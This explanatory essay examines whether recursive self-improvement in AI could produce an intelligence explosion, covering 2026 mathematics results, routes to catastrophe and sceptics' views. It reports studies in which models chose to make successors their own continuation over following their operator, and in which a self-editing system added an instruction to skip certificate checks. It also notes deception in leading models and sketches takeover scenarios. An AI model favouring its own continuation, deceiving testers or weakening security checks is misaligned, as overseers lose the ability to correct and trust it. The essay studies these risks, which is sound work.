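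The same arithmetic is behind a dispute about "emergent abilities", the name Jason Wei and colleagues (2022) used for abilities that are absent in smaller language models and present in larger ones. In their data, GPT-3 models could hardly do three-digit addition until they reached 13 billion weights, when scores rose sharply. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the tests created many of these jumps. An answer with one wrong digit earned nothing, so steady improvement on each digit didn't affect scores until models began to get whole answers right. More than 92 per cent of the reported cases in a large collection of tests were scored with one of two such all-or-nothing measures. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for arithmetic, the curves became smooth. They could also make abilities seem to emerge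 in image-recognition networks by choosing strict measures.

Later work suggests that some jumps are not artefacts of scoring. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues compared models by their loss, a measure of how badly they predict text. On several tests, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a certain level, even under measures that gave partial credit. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a small network that first memorised sums and then, much later, suddenly began to solve new ones. They found that the mechanism for the general method had been forming gradually inside the network well before its scores on new sums improved.

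Whether an ability is different in kind is also separate from how suddenly it appears. A 3D printer's head could become finer in tiny steps and eventually print circuits that no number of the old heads could print. Conversely, a score can jump suddenly because a small improvement took the system past a pass mark.

### Ceilings

Growth might also stop before any difference in kind appears. Ord lists six places where it could do so:

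- Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world, and could not predict chaotic systems far ahead.
- The solar system has one star out of some 200 billion in the galaxy, and reaching the others would be slow.
- The best possible silicon chip may fall well short of what physics allows.
- The best possible neural network may make poor use of its computation compared with some other design.
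- Training data lack a lot of information, especially about things that people do not put into words.
- Something in the original system may make it stall before it meets any of these limits.

A single star provides enough energy to run a machine far more capable than any person. A shortage of data or a flaw in the starting design could stop a system from improving long before energy does, and might leave it superhuman in some fields and mediocre in others. Ord doubts that even unlimited computing power would let current designs excel at tasks where there is no clear way to rate their output. He also infers that different intelligence explosions could end at different levels.

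A ceiling refutes the sixth step only if it is both real and low. Yudkowsky compares the argument from limits to saying that a supernova is safe because its heat is finite.

### The mathematical results of 2026

A jump is most likely to have happened already in mathematics. In July 2025, models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) calls this the tipping point. A year later, according to Fortune (2026), an AI model settled the Jacobian conjecture, a problem from 1939. OpenAI released a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations in September and results on 372 more open problems in October. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with internal Claude models.

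djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, calls the leading AI systems "superhuman" at finding solutions to open problems. Within a few months, AIs or people with heavy AI help had solved dozens of them.

*No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) argued that AI's successes were generally either counterexamples or new uses of known techniques. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted 78 counterexamples among October's 372 results, or 21 per cent.

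The claim about known techniques is partly true. The mathematician Roman Sauer was stunned to find one of his own favourite tricks in the solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart" (Proofs and Prompts, *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions*, 2026). But OpenAI's model also proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns the difficulty of finding approximate solutions to optimisation problems. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for most of her career, described its central construction as "completely new" and "alien". Aaronson, who is married to Moshkovitz, reported in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the day after the release, that hardly anyone yet understood any of the proofs. If mathematicians come to understand them within a few years, the proofs will resemble the air conditioner more than the chess manual.

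The evidence on the test of time and copies is mixed. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average October result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most came from one prompt to one agent. Running many copies does not explain results like these. Many able people had also failed to solve some of the problems over decades, so more human time had not been enough either, at least so far.

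The Navier–Stokes proof, by contrast, suggests a difference in degree. It took ten thousand agents 88 hours, which amounts to a century of work by one agent. People with weaker models and more time had also come close to the same result. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) recounts that Alpöge and another mathematician, Tristan Buckmaster, had reached a breakthrough on related problems in August, after almost a year of work with Claude and OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI's newer model also failed on most of the problems it tried in October, producing 372 results from about 4,000 problems. A cleaner test would give a 2025 model the same problems and thousands of times as much computation.

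Counting solved problems can also make steady progress look like a leap. Famous open problems are just beyond what people have managed, because people have already solved the easier ones. Suppose the difficulties of these problems are spread evenly from 100 to 200, and a system's ability rises by 10 points a month. While its ability rises from 50 to 100, it solves none of them. After that it solves a tenth of these problems every month, although it is improving no faster than before.

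Such counts also depend on how much attention the problems have received. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes a website where the mathematician Thomas Bloom lists problems posed by Paul Erdős. Between the start of 2024 and August 2025, 111 of them changed from "open" to "solved", but for some, people had only rediscovered an old solution. Rediscovery could not explain a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians have watched closely for 167 years.

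### Recursion or ordinary training

Ordinary training can explain much of this. *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation* attributes a large part of the progress to reinforcement learning on mathematics that a program can check. It predicted that models would surpass human ability once developers could also generate suitable problems automatically, because human-written problems would not be enough. This is the kind of self-improvement AlphaZero achieved, with a good evaluator and a training method that the system does not revise. OpenAI's account of the Navier–Stokes work mentions a "step change" in its internal model, a phrase that does not identify the cause.

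Recursion probably brought the proof of the Riemann hypothesis forward, but a rough calculation suggests it wasn't necessary for the proof. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of a doubling in Anthropic's pace. If that was true for all 13 months from October 2025 to the proof, which is a generous assumption, Anthropic made 26 months of progress at its old pace. Without AI's help, it would have moved at 1.2 times the old pace and needed nearly 22 months, so the same models would have arrived about nine months later, in the summer of 2027.

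VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that human researchers still set the agenda and supplied the initial strategies.

Little of the new mathematics has so far gone back into building AI. Aaronson knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results. One of them is a faster method for the Fourier transform, a calculation that computers perform constantly, but the gain is far too small to matter. The same skill might lead to better ways to train models, but a proof checker cannot confirm that a training method works, so a person or an AI would have to test it by training a model.

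## How much of the argument catastrophic risk depends on

A catastrophe could happen without an AI that is different in kind from the models before it, and such an AI might do no harm. "Catastrophe" here means that people permanently lose control of AI systems, or that AI kills a large part of humanity, whether or not anyone intended it. Most of the ways this could happen depend on only part of the six-step argument.

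### Three routes to catastrophe

In the route to catastrophe that Yudkowsky defended against Hanson, one project's AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond everyone else's before anyone outside the project can respond. This route depends on the whole argument and on the assumption that the gains stay inside one project. If rivals can copy each improvement, the leader may never get far enough ahead to overpower them.

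A catastrophe caused by a merely fast rise in AI capabilities depends on less of the argument. In this scenario, AI makes development several times as fast, perhaps at many companies at once, and safety measures fall behind. The speed-up can be constant, and a few years of it might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

A catastrophe could also happen without recursive self-improvement. People could build a dangerous system through ordinary research, and it could do harm before it has improved itself, or someone could use it to do harm.

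| Step | Sudden local leap | Fast rise | No loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The system alters what fixes its performance | Needed | Needed, though people can do part of the work | Not needed |
| 2. The changes it keeps are improvements | Needed, with little human checking | Needed, but people can help to check | Not needed |
| 3. The changes make it a better improver | Needed in round after round | Needed until research is much faster | Not needed |
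| 4. Later gains do not shrink too fast | Needed over many rounds | Needed for a few years | Not needed |
| 5. Rounds are short and inputs last | Needed within one project | Needed | Not needed |
| 6. The sum is a difference in kind | Needed, unless a huge lead in speed and numbers is enough | Not needed | Not needed |

An objection to one step can therefore rule out one route to catastrophe and leave the others open. For example, Thorstad's doubts about growth by several orders of magnitude are a strong objection to a leap in capability, but a much weaker one to a few years of fast progress.

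People who worry about RSI do not always have the same outcome in mind. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, describes a working group that tried to list the conditions under which starting it would make sense. The suggestions ranged from fixing weaknesses in computer security to making sure that the AI would not send out probes to take over most of the universe. Conitzer thinks the members were imagining different levels of success:

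- The AI is a much stronger version of today's, which hacks systems and proves theorems easily but acts mainly through computers.
- The AI also runs factories and robots, and people can still follow its reasoning.
- The AI understands the world in ways people cannot grasp. Asking for our opinion would be like asking a dog whether to move to Japan or Turkey.

Only the last of these clearly requires an AI that is qualitatively stronger. An AI that could break into most of the world's computers would be dangerous enough even if it were not.

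### A constant speed-up

In the Forethought paper on intelligence explosions, Ord argues that singularities are hard to achieve, but warns that this does not make RSI safe. Suppose capability would follow the path A(t) if people did the research, and RSI changes it to A(10t). The curve keeps its shape (exponential growth, for example, stays exponential), but each year now brings a decade of progress. A capability that used to double every year would grow about a thousandfold in a single year.

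Ord lists several dangers of speed. AI capabilities may outrun safety research, careful thought inside the company, and society's ability to respond. Larger jumps between releases leave no chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful models do. A lead of a few months also becomes a much larger lead in capability, which makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

Suppose a rival is six months behind the leading company, and lawmakers need two years to respond to a new kind of harm. If AI progress became ten times faster, those delays would equal five years and twenty years of progress at the old pace. Even at twice the pace, roughly METR's estimate for Anthropic, they would equal one year and four years.

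Faster progress is less dangerous if safety speeds up with it. AI can help with safety research, and it has already done well on safety problems with a measurable goal. It can do much less to shorten a public consultation or an election cycle, so those would fall behind even if the research kept up.

### Danger before the loop starts

*Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?*, written in 2022 by Soares and Bensinger of MIRI, argues that an AI could be dangerous before it improves itself. The first AI with general intelligence might be too complicated and untidy to redesign itself easily, but still understand molecular engineering well enough to kill everyone. Soares and Bensinger thought self-improvement could well play an important early part, but no longer thought it had to.

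Critics had asked why MIRI spent so many years on RSI if the danger didn't require it. Soares and Bensinger replied that MIRI had used the RSI argument to answer people who believed AI could never far exceed human ability, or that its arrival would leave growth rates unchanged. They said the argument's important conclusion was that a sufficiently capable AI would rapidly surpass humans. In their view, AlphaZero was an early confirmation of this, because it surpassed human knowledge of Go without redesigning itself.

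A commenter objected that this misrepresents MIRI's history, because MIRI originally planned to build a seed AI. Yudkowsky's early texts support the commenter, but the dispute is about what MIRI believed and doesn't affect the point about danger. AlphaZero is weaker evidence than Soares and Bensinger suggest, because few activities are as easy to score as Go.

The events of 2026 fit part of what Soares and Bensinger expected. AI became superhuman at solving open mathematical problems while it still needed people for the most important advances in training. AI can therefore become very capable in one field before it can run its own development. This doesn't show that the ability to kill on a large scale will also come before that point, and the molecular engineering example remains speculative. But if Soares and Bensinger are right, a proof that RSI must fizzle would not show that advanced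 AI is safe.

### Goals that go wrong and persist

To cause a catastrophe, a highly capable AI must also pursue something harmful, or obey someone who does, and get the means to act before people correct it. If it builds successors, the harmful tendency must persist in them or arise again. Anthropic accepts that full RSI might increase the risk of people losing control, and that shaping models' behaviour matters more once they build their own successors.

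Some researchers hope AI will work out how to keep later AI aligned, meaning that it pursues what people actually want. Conitzer doubts that this can replace human work. If people start the process and take no further part, the combined system is either aligned at that moment or it isn't. Designing it is the last alignment work that people do, so they have not automated the whole job. A system that began roughly aligned might find and correct its own mistakes, but whether it did would depend on how people had designed it.

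Small risks also add up over many successors. If each new model has a 99 per cent chance of keeping its predecessor's goals, and nobody corrects the failures, the chance that 69 successive models all keep them is about 50 per cent. The same arithmetic applies to an AI with harmful goals, which would also have to pass them on to its successors. Ord's worry that one unaligned AI might corrupt all later ones therefore depends on that AI being able to pass on its goals reliably, but not on fast progress.

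A flaw can persist without any goal behind it. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao et al., 2026) describes an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on the self-editing Hyperagents system. Some training tasks used websites whose security certificates no outside authority had confirmed. In response, the part of the system that makes changes added a standing instruction to skip certificate checks, which protect programs from connecting to impostors. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after further rounds on tasks without this problem.

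*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) found that models can also pass on value preferences when one learns from another's output. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, told a model to love a particular animal and had it paraphrase unrelated text. Training on the paraphrases raised a second model's preference for that animal by up to 19 percentage points. The effect appeared even when the text expressed dislike of the animal, so inspecting the content would not have revealed it. But *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes this kind of transfer to LoRA, a training method that adjusts only a small set of added weights. If so, the results may not apply to a successor that a company trains by updating all of its weights.

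Hao and Ho (2026) report the most direct experiment on successors in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*. They trained five open models on statements about what the word "I" refers to, such as the model's weights, its goal or its family of models. The statements contained no wishes or plans. Before and after this training, the models chose how to set up a more capable successor. Before training, they had the successor follow its human operator in 96 per cent of choices and made it their own continuation in 4 per cent. After training, models that had learned to identify with their goal, preferences or family made it their continuation in 43 to 48 per cent.

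In another scenario, where no option left the decision to the operator, even the untrained models gave the successor their own preferences about 98 per cent of the time. They may simply have treated their present settings as the default. These results show that a model can favour its own continuation without being trained to want it. But in every scenario the models were choosing from a list in an imagined situation, so the results don't show what a model would do with real control over training.

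Monitoring might catch such changes. *SAHOO* (2026) tracks shifts in the meaning, wording and structure of a system's output, and reports that alignment stayed stable on three types of task while quality improved. This offers some reassurance about short runs on known tasks, but Pu and colleagues consider it an open question whether goals and limits would last through a long series of updates in which the method of improvement also changes.

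### Whether anyone would stop

Even a developer who expects RSI to do more harm than good may have a reason to start it. Conitzer shows this with a game between two developers. Each gains 1 by starting RSI, and each process that starts does expected damage r to both. If r is 0.75, starting leaves a developer 0.25 better off, whatever the other does. But if both start, each ends up with 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, when each would have had 0 if neither had started. If r is 1.5, even a selfish developer has no reason to start, because it would lose 1.5 to gain 1.

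This changes if a second process adds no risk, perhaps because RSI either always destroys humanity or never does. With r at 1.5, a developer does best to hold back if its rival has held back. But if the rival has started, holding back yields −1.5 and starting yields −0.5. It is therefore stable for both to hold back, and also for both to start. Conitzer expects the truth to lie between the two versions, and notes that companies used to racing on safer systems may keep expecting each other to race.

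### The sceptics' case

In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi argued at the end of November 2025 that there was no evidence for an intelligence explosion. Experiments in self-improvement had levelled off after one or two cycles, people had devised every major new architecture since 2023, and progress had followed a smooth curve. Yearly spending on AI research had grown from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, while gains on a general knowledge test had fallen from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. El Louadi concluded that talk of extinction distracts from present harms such as job losses and the concentration of power in a few companies.

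Some of this evidence is weak. El Louadi calculated the smooth curve from the growth of training compute and a standard formula linking compute to performance, so the curve could not have shown AI making research more efficient. The knowledge test has a maximum score, so gains had to shrink as models approached it. We can infer little about the chance of an intelligence explosion now from the sixty years without one, because for most of that time no machine could do AI research.

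Evidence from 2026 has made two of El Louadi's claims out of date. J-Zero kept improving for at least ten rounds, and METR found that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI. El Louadi is still right that nobody has observed open-ended self-improvement and that no misaligned AI has caused a catastrophe.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's objection does not depend on growth rates. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. They argue that the risk depends on an AI's power, and that people decide how much power to give it. Organisations will test a system on minor decisions before trusting it with important ones, and would not give more responsibility to a robot that stole paperclips because someone had asked for them quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor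 call catastrophic misalignment "speculative", meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is.

If they are right, all three routes become much less likely, because each requires an AI or its user to gain a lot of power. But an AI might take power that nobody gave it, for instance by breaking into computers. It might also behave well in the tests and badly later. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception, but they regard it as an engineering problem and expect AI to help detect it.

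One of their supporting claims is out of date. In 2025 they had seen no rapid adoption of AI in consequential tasks, but Claude now writes most of Anthropic's code, and building the next AI is a consequential task.

O'Reilly had quoted Narayanan as expecting that even RSI would be no exception to the slow spread of technology. Narayanan took RSI more seriously in a July lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), where he said the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through RSI. He also said that language models seemed nowhere close to making the surprising connections behind great discoveries. By October that claim was out of date in mathematics, though it may still hold in fields where nobody can check answers automatically.

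Narayanan's argument about delays has lasted better. He says RSI would not by itself produce superintelligence or transform the economy, because much of the remaining work happens outside the laboratory. A new medical treatment can need 10 to 15 years of trials, however quickly an AI designs it. But such delays slow down benefits more than they prevent harm. New treatments take years partly because regulators require trials, whereas an attacker using a computer virus or a biological weapon would not seek approval. The attacker would still need materials and time, so Narayanan and Kapoor want stronger computer security and better screening of purchases that could help make a biological weapon. A fast rise in capability would leave less time to put those defences in place.
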